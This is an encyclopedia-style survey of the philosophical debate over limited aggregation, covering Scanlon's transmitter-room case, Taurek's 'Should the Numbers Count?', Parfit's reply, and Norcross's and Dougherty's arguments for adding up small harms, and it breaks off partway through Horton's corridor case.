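# Limited aggregation: can many small losses outweigh large gains to a few?

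## The question and the cases that raise it

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy about choices in which helping some people means not helping others. Its defenders think that many people's weaker reasons for help can together outweigh one person's stronger reason, as long as the weaker ones are not too weak by comparison. Full aggregationists add up everything, so they think that enough small losses outweigh any loss, however terrible. At the other extreme, philosophers who reject aggregation altogether think that numbers make no difference and that help should go to whoever has most at stake.

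The disagreement affects ordinary budgets as well as emergencies. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, asks whether a charity with limited funds should pay for life-saving dialysis for one patient or cataract operations for many. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, raises the same problem about public spending on health. Much of the argument uses invented cases, because they let the writer fix what each person stands to lose and vary only the number of people.

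### Jones and the World Cup

Writers on aggregation keep returning to a case from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed, and he is getting agonising electric shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is showing a World Cup match to many viewers, and the match has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon asks whether to rescue him now or after the match, and whether it matters if one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

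Because the injury will not worsen, the choice is between sparing one man an hour of agony and sparing each viewer the loss of fifteen minutes of football. If a hundred million people each miss fifteen minutes, they miss twenty-five million hours in total, or more than 2,800 years of television.

Let *j* be how bad the hour of shocks is for Jones, and *v* how bad the interruption is for one viewer. If both are finite amounts on the same scale, *n* viewers lose more in total than Jones does whenever *n* is greater than *j*/*v*. If his hour is a million times as bad as one viewer's interruption, the break-even audience is a million, and a hundred million viewers lose a hundred times as much as he does. A higher ratio only raises the audience needed. Most people who want to rescue Jones at once think that no audience would be large enough to change their answer, and they do not see that answer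 as depending on such a ratio.

Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that the case appeals to convictions people commonly hold. One reader replied that Jones needs rescue from a harm while the viewers merely miss a benefit, so the verdict may reflect a preference for preventing harms and have little to do with numbers. The reader added that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers.

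A choice in which both sides face harm avoids the first worry. According to Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, many people would still save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. The worry about large numbers applies to this case as much as to Jones.

### Paralysis and drowning

Other cases make it hard to accept that one should always help the person with most to lose, as Jones alone might suggest. Hart thinks one should save a hundred people from paraplegia, the loss of the use of the legs, rather than one person from death. *How to Count Sore Throats* compares one death with 1,000 cases of full-body paralysis and also favours saving the thousand. These figures are illustrations, and neither paper derives them. The judgement behind them is that, at some number, people facing something less bad than death should be saved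 instead of one person facing death.

The remaining case has equal losses on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone left on the other will drown. The example descends from a case about a scarce drug, which Lawlor (2006) sets out in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. David needs the whole supply to survive, while five other people each need only a fifth of it.

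Nearly everyone would save the five. Scanlon (2025) recalls in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that it had seemed clear to him that doing anything else would be wrong. John Taurek, who discussed the drug case in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), famously disagreed. He wrote that he found it difficult to understand the reasoning that five deaths are a greater evil than one.

### Claims, and two ways to compare them

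Some vocabulary makes it easier to see how these judgements fit together. A *claim* is a person's moral reason to be helped or spared. She has one whenever a choice affects how well her life goes. Bourguignon and Mossé tie a claim to a person's interest in not having to bear a burden, and they add that it need not be a right. So every football viewer has a claim, though a slight one. (Some authors speak of "complaints" instead.)

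The *strength* of a claim is how much the person stands to gain or lose. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) says it depends on the extent of the harm and notes that one might give extra weight to people who are badly off. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.

*Aggregation* means combining different people's claims so that many together can outweigh one. The alternative is *pairwise comparison*, in which claims are compared one against one and the strongest single claim prevails. Otsuka states the underlying principle that the aid we owe depends on individuals' claims considered one by one, never on their sum.

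In the transmitter room case, pairwise comparison means comparing Jones with each viewer in turn, and he wins every time. The number of viewers doesn't affect the result, because a larger audience only adds comparisons that he also wins. But a person facing death also wins every comparison with a person facing paralysis, so under the same procedure we would let a billion people lose the use of their legs to save one life. Hart calls that conclusion unacceptable. In the rocks case, every comparison is a draw, so the procedure gives no reason to go to the five.

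The three judgements seem right when we compare what each person stands to lose. In Jones's case, no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes, however many people are watching. Francis makes the same point about headaches set against a death: if nobody prevents the headaches, many people will have one, but nobody will suffer anything worse. Unlike a viewer, a person facing paralysis stands to lose something of the same order as a life, and a rescuer who ignored her would seem not to have grasped what was happening to her.

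Each swimmer on the rocks has as much to lose as any other, so the groups differ only in number. A coin toss would give each swimmer an even chance, but it would do the same if there were only one person on each rock, so the other four would make no difference to the decision.

Hart puts these thoughts in terms of respect. He says that setting the football against Jones's pain would trivialise the pain, and that leaving out the paralysed would fail to recognise what is at stake for them. This fairly describes how people react to the cases, but it may not explain much. Bourguignon and Mossé object, about a related case, that calling a choice disrespectful comes close to restating the judgement that it is wrong.

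None of the obvious rules gives all of these answers. If we add up every claim, we save the five and the paralysed, but leave Jones where he is once the audience is big enough. If we help whoever has the strongest claim, we free Jones but abandon the paralysed. We could amend the second rule to count numbers only when claims are equal. We would then save the five swimmers, but still not help people whose losses fall just short of the greatest.

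An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how badly this can go. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The single person has slightly more to lose than any of the million, so even the amended rule favors saving that person and letting the million suffer.

A rule that ignores every loss below a fixed size and adds up the rest looks more promising. If the floor is set somewhere between a missed quarter of an hour and paralysis, the rule gives the right answer in all three cases, but it fails in similar ones. Scanlon points out that if nobody is hurt and the station only has to choose a time for routine maintenance, the number of people watching should affect the choice. A rule that always ignores small losses cannot explain why. The rule also allows enough losses just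 above the floor to outweigh a death. Whether a small loss counts seems to depend on what it is weighed against, and limited aggregationists base their test of relevance on this idea.

### Separate persons and principles nobody could reject

People resist adding up claims across different people for a deeper reason than the oddity of leaving Jones in the transmitter room. A person can sensibly accept an hour of pain today for a larger benefit next year, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. Adding up effects within one life is called *intrapersonal aggregation*, and few people object to it. But if Jones endures the shocks so that others can watch football, he gets no benefit in return, and the pleasure is divided among the viewers, so no single person experiences the total.

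The American political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total well-being, ignores this fact, which he called the *separateness of persons*. Steuwer argues that respecting it requires considering each person's point of view separately.

It is less clear that the separateness of persons rules out adding. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues instead that if each person matters independently, five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, and only a view that adds can fully respect that. Francis concludes more cautiously that if the separateness of persons matters, a moral theory needs some place for comparing what one individual stands to lose with what another does. It does not follow that such comparisons are all that matters.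 That seems right, and it leaves limited aggregation open as a way of respecting the separateness of persons.

Scanlon's own theory, *contractualism*, centers on comparing individuals. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test such a principle, we compare what each person could say against it on her own behalf with what other people could say against the alternatives. If the principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, I cannot reasonably reject it.

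Only personal reasons count, and Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this excludes appeals to the overall value of an outcome and the summing of harms and benefits across people. A viewer can object to missing part of the match, but not on behalf of a hundred million others, because their losses do not happen to her.

This form of contractualism therefore supports freeing Jones. He would have a far stronger objection to a principle that left him in the transmitter room than any one viewer would have to a principle that freed him. But it has the same problems as pairwise comparison in the paralysis and rocks cases, and Scanlon now thinks that barring aggregation altogether was a mistake.

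### The range of views

The main positions differ on how far claims can be combined. Francis calls the intermediate view "partial aggregation", and Hart calls the two extremes "anti-aggregation" and "pure aggregation".

| View | How claims combine | Jones or the viewers | One death or many paralysed | One swimmer or five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | The strongest single claim decides | Jones | The person facing death | A draw |
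| No aggregation, except between equal claims | The strongest claim decides, and numbers break exact ties | Jones | The person facing death | The five |
| Limited aggregation | Weaker claims add up if they are strong enough beside the strongest competing claim | Jones | The paralysed, if there are enough of them | The five |
| Full aggregation | All claims add up | The viewers, if there are enough of them | The paralysed, if there are enough of them | The five |

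Limited aggregation matches the common judgement in every column, but this is weak evidence for it, because philosophers designed it to do so. Hart lists the verdicts an ideal version would give and then looks for a principle that yields them. Francis assumes the view without further argument because many people find its verdicts extremely plausible. A defender still has to explain why a claim should lose all its force when it competes with a much stronger one.

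Artificial intelligence (AI) may raise the same question on a much larger scale. Suppose that *adopters*, the people and organisations that use AI early or heavily, gain a great deal from it, while billions of other people each lose a little *influence*, the ability to affect the economic, political and cultural decisions that shape their lives. A full aggregationist would add up the losses, which could well exceed the gains. Pairwise comparison favours the adopters, provided that at least one of them gains more than any other person loses. But unlike Jones, who is in agony, some adopters may already be comfortable, which would weaken their claims on any view that gives priority to the badly off. For a limited aggregationist, much depends on whether a small loss of influence is more like missing fifteen minutes of a football match or losing the use of one's legs.

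## Taurek's case against counting numbers

Taurek concluded that someone who can save either David or the five others has no duty to save the five. He took all six deaths seriously. His argument starts with what David may do, and much of the dispute is about whether that affects what the rest of us may do.

### From David's choice to a stranger's

Suppose David owns a drug that he needs to survive, and five strangers need it too. Taurek thinks David does nothing wrong by taking it himself. None of the five has a right to the drug, so the five together have no right to it either, and they would be murderers if they killed him to get it.

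Someone might tell David that his death would be bad but five deaths would be far worse. Taurek imagines him asking, "Worse for whom?" David's death is worse for David, and each stranger's death is worse for that stranger. Taurek could think of nothing to tell David that should make him prefer the strangers' survival to his own. He found it absurd to appeal to the greater happiness in five lives than in one, and no less absurd to appeal to the greater value of five human beings.

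Many people would agree that David may keep his drug. Taurek's controversial claim is that if the drug belonged to somebody else, the owner may also give it to David. He holds that if a person may spare himself a loss rather than spare a stranger some other loss, then a third party with no special obligations may also choose to spare that person. This is because the third party is allowed to take the same interest in that person's welfare as the person does himself.

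Most of us think a man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. On Taurek's principle, a bystander who could prevent either loss without losing anything herself may therefore save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek saw that this result is odd, but he accepted it. He allowed that he might help the person with more to lose if the gap between the losses were wide enough, but he thought the other person should then want that too.

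Taurek addressed a separate argument to people who think a rescuer may favour a friend. Suppose I can give a drug either to David, whom I know and like, or to five strangers. Many people think I may give David all of it. But if the badness of five deaths gave me a duty to save the five, Taurek did not see how my liking for David could release me from it. An army doctor with a little of the army's drug left would have to give it to five soldiers even if she preferred to save a foreign friend. Taurek concluded that either I do wrong by saving David or nobody had a duty to save the five in the first place, and he accepted the second.

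### Nobody suffers the sum

Both arguments challenge the idea that five deaths are simply a worse outcome than one. Taurek thought that calling an outcome worse, without saying for whom, implies that everybody ought to prefer the alternative. David would then have a moral failing if he preferred to live. Taurek did not think this preference was a moral failing, so he refused to call the five deaths worse.

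Taurek also thought that adding up lives treats people like valuable objects. If a fire threatened five precious objects in one room and one equally precious object in another, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what it means to that person. When five people die, each loses no more than someone who dies alone, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

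"Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek wrote. If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine as a result. He imagines a crowd asking you to bear a considerable pain so that each of them can avoid a lesser one. No member of the crowd can give you a good reason to do this for his sake alone. Taurek thinks the crowd therefore has none either, and he calls it contemptible for its members to appeal to the size of their total pain.

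This is close to pairwise comparison, but Taurek says explicitly that he is not arguing for a duty to spare someone merely because their pain is greater than anyone else's.

### The coin and the rescue ship

If all six people are strangers to him, Taurek has no reason to prefer any of them. He says he would flip a coin, which gives each person an even chance and seems to him the best way to express equal concern. He would do the same with fifty people on one side. Sanders, in *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* (1988), extends the example to one person against ten billion.

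Many philosophers read Taurek as saying that the rescuer *must* flip a coin. Muñoz (2024) disagrees in *Each Counts for One*. On his reading, Taurek says that he himself would flip a coin out of equal concern, but thinks a rescuer may also save either group without flipping one.

Taurek does allow numbers to matter in one kind of case. A volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a handful in the south, and the captain of the only coast guard ship is halfway between them. Almost everyone thinks he should go north at once. Taurek concedes that the captain may have a duty to do so, but denies that this is because more deaths would be worse.

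His explanation is that the ship belongs to all the islanders. Suppose they bought it together, and none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted. Each could then accept a policy of saving the larger group, because it maximises his chance of rescue. If there are six islanders and chance will put one of them alone in the south, the policy gives each a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in two for a coin toss. The captain can therefore justify sailing north by this agreement, without claiming that the deaths of the people in the south matter less.

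Taurek notes, however, that if the southerners already live in the south, they can see that the policy gives them a worse chance than the northerners for the same contribution. They could reasonably hold out for a fairer policy or a smaller payment. If the northerners answered that morality favours the larger number, Taurek thinks it would be less hypocritical simply to force the southerners to go along. So an agreement of this kind can justify saving the many only when it serves each person's interests beforehand, and in practice people often know beforehand who lives where.

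### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, begins with the arm, because that case shows how much Taurek's principle would prove. Call the person whose life is in danger X and the person who may lose an arm Y. Parfit points out that these three beliefs cannot all be true:

- If we can save either X's life or Y's arm, and it costs us nothing to do either, we ought to save X's life.
- We have no duty to save X's life at the cost of our own arm.
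- Whether we ought to save X's life cannot depend on whether it would cost us nothing or our own arm.

Taurek keeps the second and third beliefs and gives up the first. Parfit thinks few people would do the same, since the third is much less plausible than the first. The permission to keep one's arm is *agent-relative*, meaning it lets each person give priority to himself. If Y may save his own arm, then I may save mine. It does not follow that I may save Y's arm and let X die, because I would lose nothing by saving X instead.

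The same distinction blocks the inference from what David may do to what a bystander may do. David may keep his drug because the life he would be giving up is his own. Parfit also distinguishes a friend we love from an acquaintance we merely like. Losing someone we love is a terrible loss to us, which might explain why we may save him rather than the five. If we only slightly prefer David, perhaps we should save the five.

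This is a powerful objection, and Taurek's 1977 paper contains little that answers it. Taurek thinks we may care about someone as much as that person cares about himself. This is true of people we love, but it doesn't show that we may give any stranger the priority he may give himself. David's wish to live also doesn't prove that the two outcomes are equally bad. Parfit says that a person can prefer the worse outcome without any moral failing when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him.

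Parfit agrees that fifty headaches are not a migraine, but says that people who add up pains claim only that many lesser pains can together be as *bad* as a greater one. I might judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for me than a single migraine, because I would suffer more. If fifty people instead each had one headache about as bad as those, Parfit thinks the total suffering would be about the same. The phrase "sum of suffering" has the same meaning in both cases, so someone who understands it in the first should understand it in the second.

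Parfit finds Taurek's idea in C. S. Lewis, who argued that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering because no one suffers it. Parfit replies that if a sum is real only when one person feels it, we might equally insist that the person feel it all at one moment, and then a long pain would be no worse than a brief one.

In *Taurekian Anti-Aggregationist Axiology*, Thielmann (2023) objects that Parfit misrepresents Taurek here, because the difference between adding within a life and adding across lives is crucial. The separateness of persons gives this objection some force, since only someone who has all fifty headaches herself can compare the whole experience with a migraine.

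Taurek's *Reply to Parfit's "Innumerate Ethics"* appeared posthumously in 2021. He suspected that sums of suffering across individuals are a "metaphysical fiction", and held that pain is a magnitude we cannot add across people. According to Muñoz, he had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent. The metaphysical claim seems to overstate his case, since we can count the headaches in an office as easily as the headaches in a week. Taurek needs instead the moral claim that the count makes no difference, a reading Parfit had already offered him. That claim implies that one person's headache is just as bad as a million equal headaches in different people.

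Parfit also doubts that our sympathy for a person facing one great harm supports Taurek. We may want to help whoever would otherwise end up worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than any number of blind people from developing arthritis. Whichever we choose, somebody ends up with both conditions, and many of us would help the blind. If so, we were not moved by the size of the single greatest harm.

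Parfit ends his paper by arguing that Taurek's concern for equality supports counting numbers. We save the larger number, he says, because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### Whether equality settles the matter

Taurek had made the opposite accusation, that a policy of saving the many fails to show equal concern for everyone. Muñoz argues that neither side can win the dispute by appealing to equal concern.

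He compares moral rules with voting rules. Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each votes for his or her own rescue. Parfit's view works like majority rule, so Bob and Cait outvote Al. Taurek's view works like a unanimity rule: if anyone objects, neither option beats the other, and the rescuer may choose either. Each person counts for one under both rules, because both satisfy *anonymity*, which means that swapping the names attached to the votes never changes the result.

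The rules differ on what Muñoz calls *responsiveness*. A responsive rule lets one changed vote break a tie. Majority rule does this, but unanimity does not. Frances Kamm and Scanlon both argue that an additional person should be able to break a tie. Muñoz replies that equality alone does not require this. A rule that demands two-thirds of the votes treats voters equally, but under it three against two is a tie, and it remains one if a single voter moves from the larger side to the smaller.

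Kamm also argues by comparing outcomes. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, since it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone, because the two outcomes differ only in who survives. Therefore, saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al.

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second step. Al's death and Bob's death may be *on a par*, meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways. If so, we cannot always substitute one for the other in comparisons. Letting Cait die when we could have saved her with Bob is a sheer loss, whereas letting both of them die to save Al is a trade-off. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, concedes that Taurek must then give up the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the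 third. He argues that a suitable account of value can do without this principle. Giving it up is a substantial drawback, but it does not make Taurek's view inconsistent.

Even so, Muñoz does not accept Taurek's view, which he finds extreme, "bordering on incredible". He conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count, and he says the last paragraph of Taurek's 2021 reply inspired this conjecture.

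*Save the Five* directly challenges that conjecture. It starts from the premise that if we can raise one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, we should. Six people are numbered one to six, and a die roll has decided which of them will be alone on a small island. The rescuer doesn't know the result. For each person in turn, she can choose to save him only if his number came up, which gives him a one-in-six chance, or only if it did not, which gives him five in six. By the premise, she should choose the better chance every time. Together, those six choices amount to sending the ship to the five.

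To resist this argument, a follower of Taurek must either reject the premise in some form or say that the rescuer's duty ends once she knows who is where. It would be strange if she were released from it just by learning that the person alone is second in alphabetical order. But the person on the small island might answer that her ignorance doesn't matter, since *he* knows where he is and will die if the ship goes elsewhere. Taurek cared about what one could say to David, and David can make the same complaint. The argument is therefore stronger when nobody knows who will be alone than when the people in danger already know.

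### Coins, weighted lotteries and the larger group

A rescuer can give David a chance without giving him an even chance. In 2004, Jens Timmermann proposed an "individualist lottery" that gives each of the six people an equal chance of being selected. If David is selected, he gets the drug. If any of the five is selected, all five get it, because there is enough for them all. *Save the Five* gives the odds as five to one in favour of the larger group.

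| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The averages come from multiplying the size of each group by its chance of survival and adding the results. For the weighted lottery, this is five-sixths of five plus one-sixth of one. Taurek would not accept these averages as a reason to choose between the procedures, because they add up lives.

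The weighted lottery answers the complaint that extra people make no difference. Each additional person improves the prospects of everyone in his group, and David still has some chance. But it gives up equal chances, and one time in six it lets five people die to save one. With fifty people against David, his chance falls to one in fifty-one, and the average number of survivors is about forty-nine. The coin toss would save only 25.5 on average, which is a very large loss to anyone who thinks extra deaths matter at all.

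Lawlor thinks that numbers and equal chances both matter, so we should neither always save the larger group nor always toss a coin. Parfit agrees that there is something to be said for giving David a chance, but thinks the five lives outweigh it. He adds that a coin toss can only transfer David's bad luck to somebody else and cannot remove the unfairness.

### What happens to small losses

On Taurek's view, interrupting a football match for a hundred million fans counts no more against Jones's agony than interrupting it for one. It doesn't automatically follow that we must free Jones, since Taurek denies any general duty to spare the greater pain. That depends on whether a single viewer, if the choice were hers, ought to give up fifteen minutes of the match for him. Presumably she should, in which case the number of other viewers makes no difference.

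But Taurek's reason for ignoring the size of the audience also applies to large losses, since no single person suffers five deaths or misses twenty-five million hours of football. If five equal deaths do not add up to something worse than one, a crowd's headaches cannot add up to something worse than a migraine. Anyone who dismisses the headaches for this reason must also give up the usual reason for rescuing the five swimmers.

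Parfit suggests we could say that how urgent a person's claim is does not always match how bad the outcome would be. A million minor pains might then be a worse outcome than one person's agony, but we should still relieve the agony. We should also save a million people rather than one if they all faced the same harm. This would protect Jones without making the number of deaths irrelevant, but we would still have to explain why we should sometimes allow the worse outcome. We cannot explain it by saying that nobody suffers the sum of the pains, because nobody suffers the sum of many deaths either.

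## The case for adding up every loss

Few people find full aggregation attractive when they think about Jones, so its defenders tend to start with other judgements that almost everyone shares. They argue that nobody can keep all of these judgements while refusing to add up small losses.

### From one death to many headaches

The *spectrum argument* connects a terrible harm to a trivial one through a series of harms in between. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Norcross uses it to argue against the belief that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches.

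This belief can't rest on a general rule that a worse harm outweighs any number of lesser ones. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but it isn't worse for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions of people to have headaches. In the same way, a broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but many sprains are worse than one break. Norcross thinks the pattern continues all the way up:

- One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations.
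- Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries.
- After more steps of this kind, we reach a number of broken ankles that is less bad than some larger number of sprains.
- Those sprains are less bad than some still larger number of mild headaches.

To join these steps, Norcross needs "worse than" to be *transitive*, the principle about chains of comparisons that Muñoz thought a follower of Taurek must give up. If it holds, each group of harms in the list is worse than everything before it, so some number of headaches is worse than one death.

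The argument doesn't show how large that number is. If there are ten steps and each needs a hundred times as many people as the one before, we need 100<sup>10</sup> headaches, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. Norcross also uses a shorter chain, in which one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion headaches. So someone could accept the argument and still doubt that any real television audience is big enough to outweigh Jones.

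Anyone who rejects the conclusion but keeps transitivity has to reject a step. The most obvious candidate is the step from death to a lesser harm, since death takes away everything a person has. But rejecting it would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously believes this. Limited aggregationists can't reject this step, because they accept that enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death. They would have to claim that some harm less serious than death outweighs any number of slightly milder harms, which seems even less plausible.

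But the chain must eventually reach a headache. If the gaps between harms kept shrinking, it could go on forever without getting there, just as someone who keeps walking half the remaining distance to a wall never touches it. A full aggregationist can avoid this by using a few larger steps, but larger steps are easier to reject. The argument works best when there are enough steps that each one seems acceptable, but few enough that the chain ends.

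### Choices that run in a circle

The other way to resist is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross describes a driver who can send a runaway trolley down any one of three tracks. The left track leads to one death, the middle track to a million broken legs, and the right track to ten billion headaches. If he does nothing, the trolley's three cars separate and cause all three harms. Suppose he thinks the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death. Whichever track he picks, he thinks another would have been better.

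The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that we should accept circles like this. Temkin compares a series of very long lives, all worth living. The first contains two years of torture, and each later life contains a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long. Each life seems worse than the one before. But after twenty-four doublings the pain is only a sore hangnail, lasting more than 32 million years, and many people would prefer that to the torture.

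Norcross doesn't trust this preference. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as about 2.6 minutes out of an eighty-year life, and nobody can imagine having a hangnail for millions of years. The same doubt applies to what people say about a hundred million football viewers and to the later steps of the spectrum argument, though in those steps we can at least compare the two harms by asking how many of one would be as bad as the other.

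Limited aggregationists also face a circle, and theirs can arise with smaller numbers. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu uses three sample verdicts: we should save twenty people's arms rather than one life, twenty fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers. Imagine a rescuer who can save one life, twenty arms or four hundred fingers, each belonging to a different person. If she compares the options in pairs, the arms beat the life, the fingers beat the arms, and the life beats the fingers.

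John Halstead objects in *The Numbers Always Count* (2016) that limited aggregation breaks two common axioms of rational choice, transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under the second, whether you should pick one option over another doesn't depend on whether a third is available.

Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation at least keeps the rescuer from cycling among the three options. On his view, a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim it competes with. When all three options are open, the fingers compete with a life, so they don't count. The arms still count, and twenty of them outweigh the life, so she saves the arms. If the life is no longer in danger, the fingers count again and she saves them instead.

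This does make her choice between arms and fingers depend on an option she won't take. A defender can reply that the option is relevant, because what I can reasonably ask of a doctor depends on who else is in the waiting room. That reply is fair when the doctor then treats the sicker patient. It is less convincing here, where the person in danger of death dies anyway and four hundred people lose their fingers because that person's life was at stake.

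### Risks people take to cure a headache

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses everyday risks to get from headaches to a death more quickly. Suppose ten million people have headaches, and each can drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller at a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal crash. Hardly anyone would call the trip unreasonable. If all ten million go, the expected number of deaths is one.

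If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 percent. Together, ten million sensible decisions amount to something close to trading one life for the relief of ten million headaches.

In Norcross's own example, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, so five deaths are expected and the chance that nobody dies is below 1 percent. He thinks it is better for one person to die than for five million people to run that risk, and better for them to run it than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a whole day. By transitivity, one death is better than day-long headaches for five million people, which is fewer than the number who watch many football matches.

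The best reply is that each driver accepts a tiny risk of death to cure her own headache, so someone who cares about the separateness of persons has no reason to object. If we let one person die to cure five million strangers' headaches, he bears the whole loss and gets no relief. We can therefore allow the driving without accepting that we may sacrifice him, even if the expected loss of life is greater when they drive.

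Norcross had already tried to answer this reply in his 1997 paper, using the example of speed limits. A national limit of fifty miles an hour would almost certainly save many lives in the United States each year, and the main downside would be inconvenience. Most people still don't think the country is obliged to adopt one, even though many of the victims of faster traffic never agreed to the risk. Some are children or pedestrians, and others die from the air pollution caused by burning more fuel, perhaps without ever going near a car.

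He also argues that it doesn't matter if we can't name the victims. In one of his cases, a dictator has set up a computer to choose at random which of two prisoners to spare. An official unplugs it, and both die. If the selection was truly random, there is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, but he thinks the official has still done something as bad as killing one person.

Norcross argues that we can't explain why we tolerate road deaths by saying that a government only lets them happen, whereas killing a person to cure headaches is much worse. He imagines a man called Fred, who has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in a nearby town. On the way to the last train that will get him there in time, Fred passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he walked on, he would only be letting the baby die, but most people would be just as appalled as if he had killed someone to cure the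 headaches.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls Norcross's analogy dubious, and at least one good reason to agree is that faster roads benefit people more than avoiding a headache would. A commuter who saves ten minutes on 240 working days a year saves 1,600 hours over forty years, all within one life. Even people who never drive usually depend on food and medical supplies that come by road. For most of them, the roads are probably worth the risk.

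Actual policy isn't purely aggregative either. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating points out that American health and safety standards often demand more precaution than balancing costs and benefits would justify. He argues that both law and ordinary morality give avoiding serious harm priority over providing benefits. But someone who gains almost nothing from faster traffic and dies of the pollution is very similar to the person sacrificed to spare others headaches. Norcross therefore has a point unless we would slow the traffic for her.

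### Taking the same small risk again and again

Norcross's arguments depend on the assumption that we should choose whatever leads to the better outcome, which many opponents of aggregation reject. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) tries to derive a similar conflict without claiming that any outcome is better than another.

Suppose someone has swallowed poison and has a headache. You can bring her one of two antidotes. The first is certain to save her life but won't help her headache. The second will almost certainly save her life and relieve her headache, but it has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case she dies. If it is all right to drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway, it seems all right to bring the riskier antidote.

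Suppose you face the same choice every day with a different patient. If you may bring the riskier antidote to one, you may apparently bring it to each. Over a long enough series, it becomes as close to certain as you like that about one patient in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches. Dougherty adds that if it would be wrong to cause this result directly, it must be wrong to make it nearly certain. So we can't both allow the small risks and insist that no number of cured headaches justifies letting someone die. He takes no position on which belief to give up.

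Dougherty argues that if you may take the risk once, you may take it a billion times, because the patients' risks are independent. Whatever you gave Smith yesterday, Roberts faces the same one-in-a-billion risk today. The case would be different if you were putting children into a small lifeboat and each extra child doubled the chance that it sank, because the earlier choices would make the next one more dangerous. Dougherty is replying to the view that you may take the risk once but not a billion times. Parfit held something like this view, since he thought that we shouldn't ignore a tiny chance when people will take it very often.

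A more promising answer is that the riskier antidote gives every patient better prospects, whereas leaving someone to die to cure other people's headaches does not. Dougherty tests this with a case in which a billion people have swallowed the poison. You can make either a billion vials of the plain antidote or one fewer vial of an antidote that also cures headaches, and a giant roulette wheel will distribute the vials at random. If everyone would take a one-in-a-billion risk of death to lose a headache, the second antidote improves everyone's prospects, but one person is certain to die. Dougherty thinks choosing it would clearly be wrong.

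He admits that he is relying on readers to share this reaction, and some won't. Before the wheel spins, every patient could have asked for the better antidote for her own sake. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that philosophers are mistaken to treat risk the same way in every case. He would judge by people's prospects in some cases where everyone's claims favor the same option when the agent has to act. This fits the series of patients well, since each is better off with the riskier antidote. It doesn't support leaving Jones in the transmitter room, because his interests conflict with the viewers' from the start. Contractualists disagree about how far a person's prospects can justify the harm she ends up suffering.

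### Horton's corridor

A different argument does not depend on the people at risk also benefiting. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, aims to show that no form of limited aggregation is adequate when risk is involved. Wu reconstructs the argument with slightly simplified cases.

Suppose you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, but doing so has a one-in-*N* chance of killing somebody else, where *N* is enormous. It seems permissible to snap, and perhaps you should. People drive to fetch aspirin for each other even though driving slightly endangers others on the road. But suppose one snap would cure *N* headaches and kill one random person out of *N* others. A limited aggregationist says you must not snap.

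Now imagine walking down a corridor with *N* rooms on each side and one person in each room. The people on the left have headaches, and the people on the right do not. At each pair of rooms there is a button. Pressing it cures the person on the left and gives the person on the right one of the *N* tickets in a lottery. At the end of the corridor, a machine draws one of the *N* tickets and kills the person holding it, if there is one.

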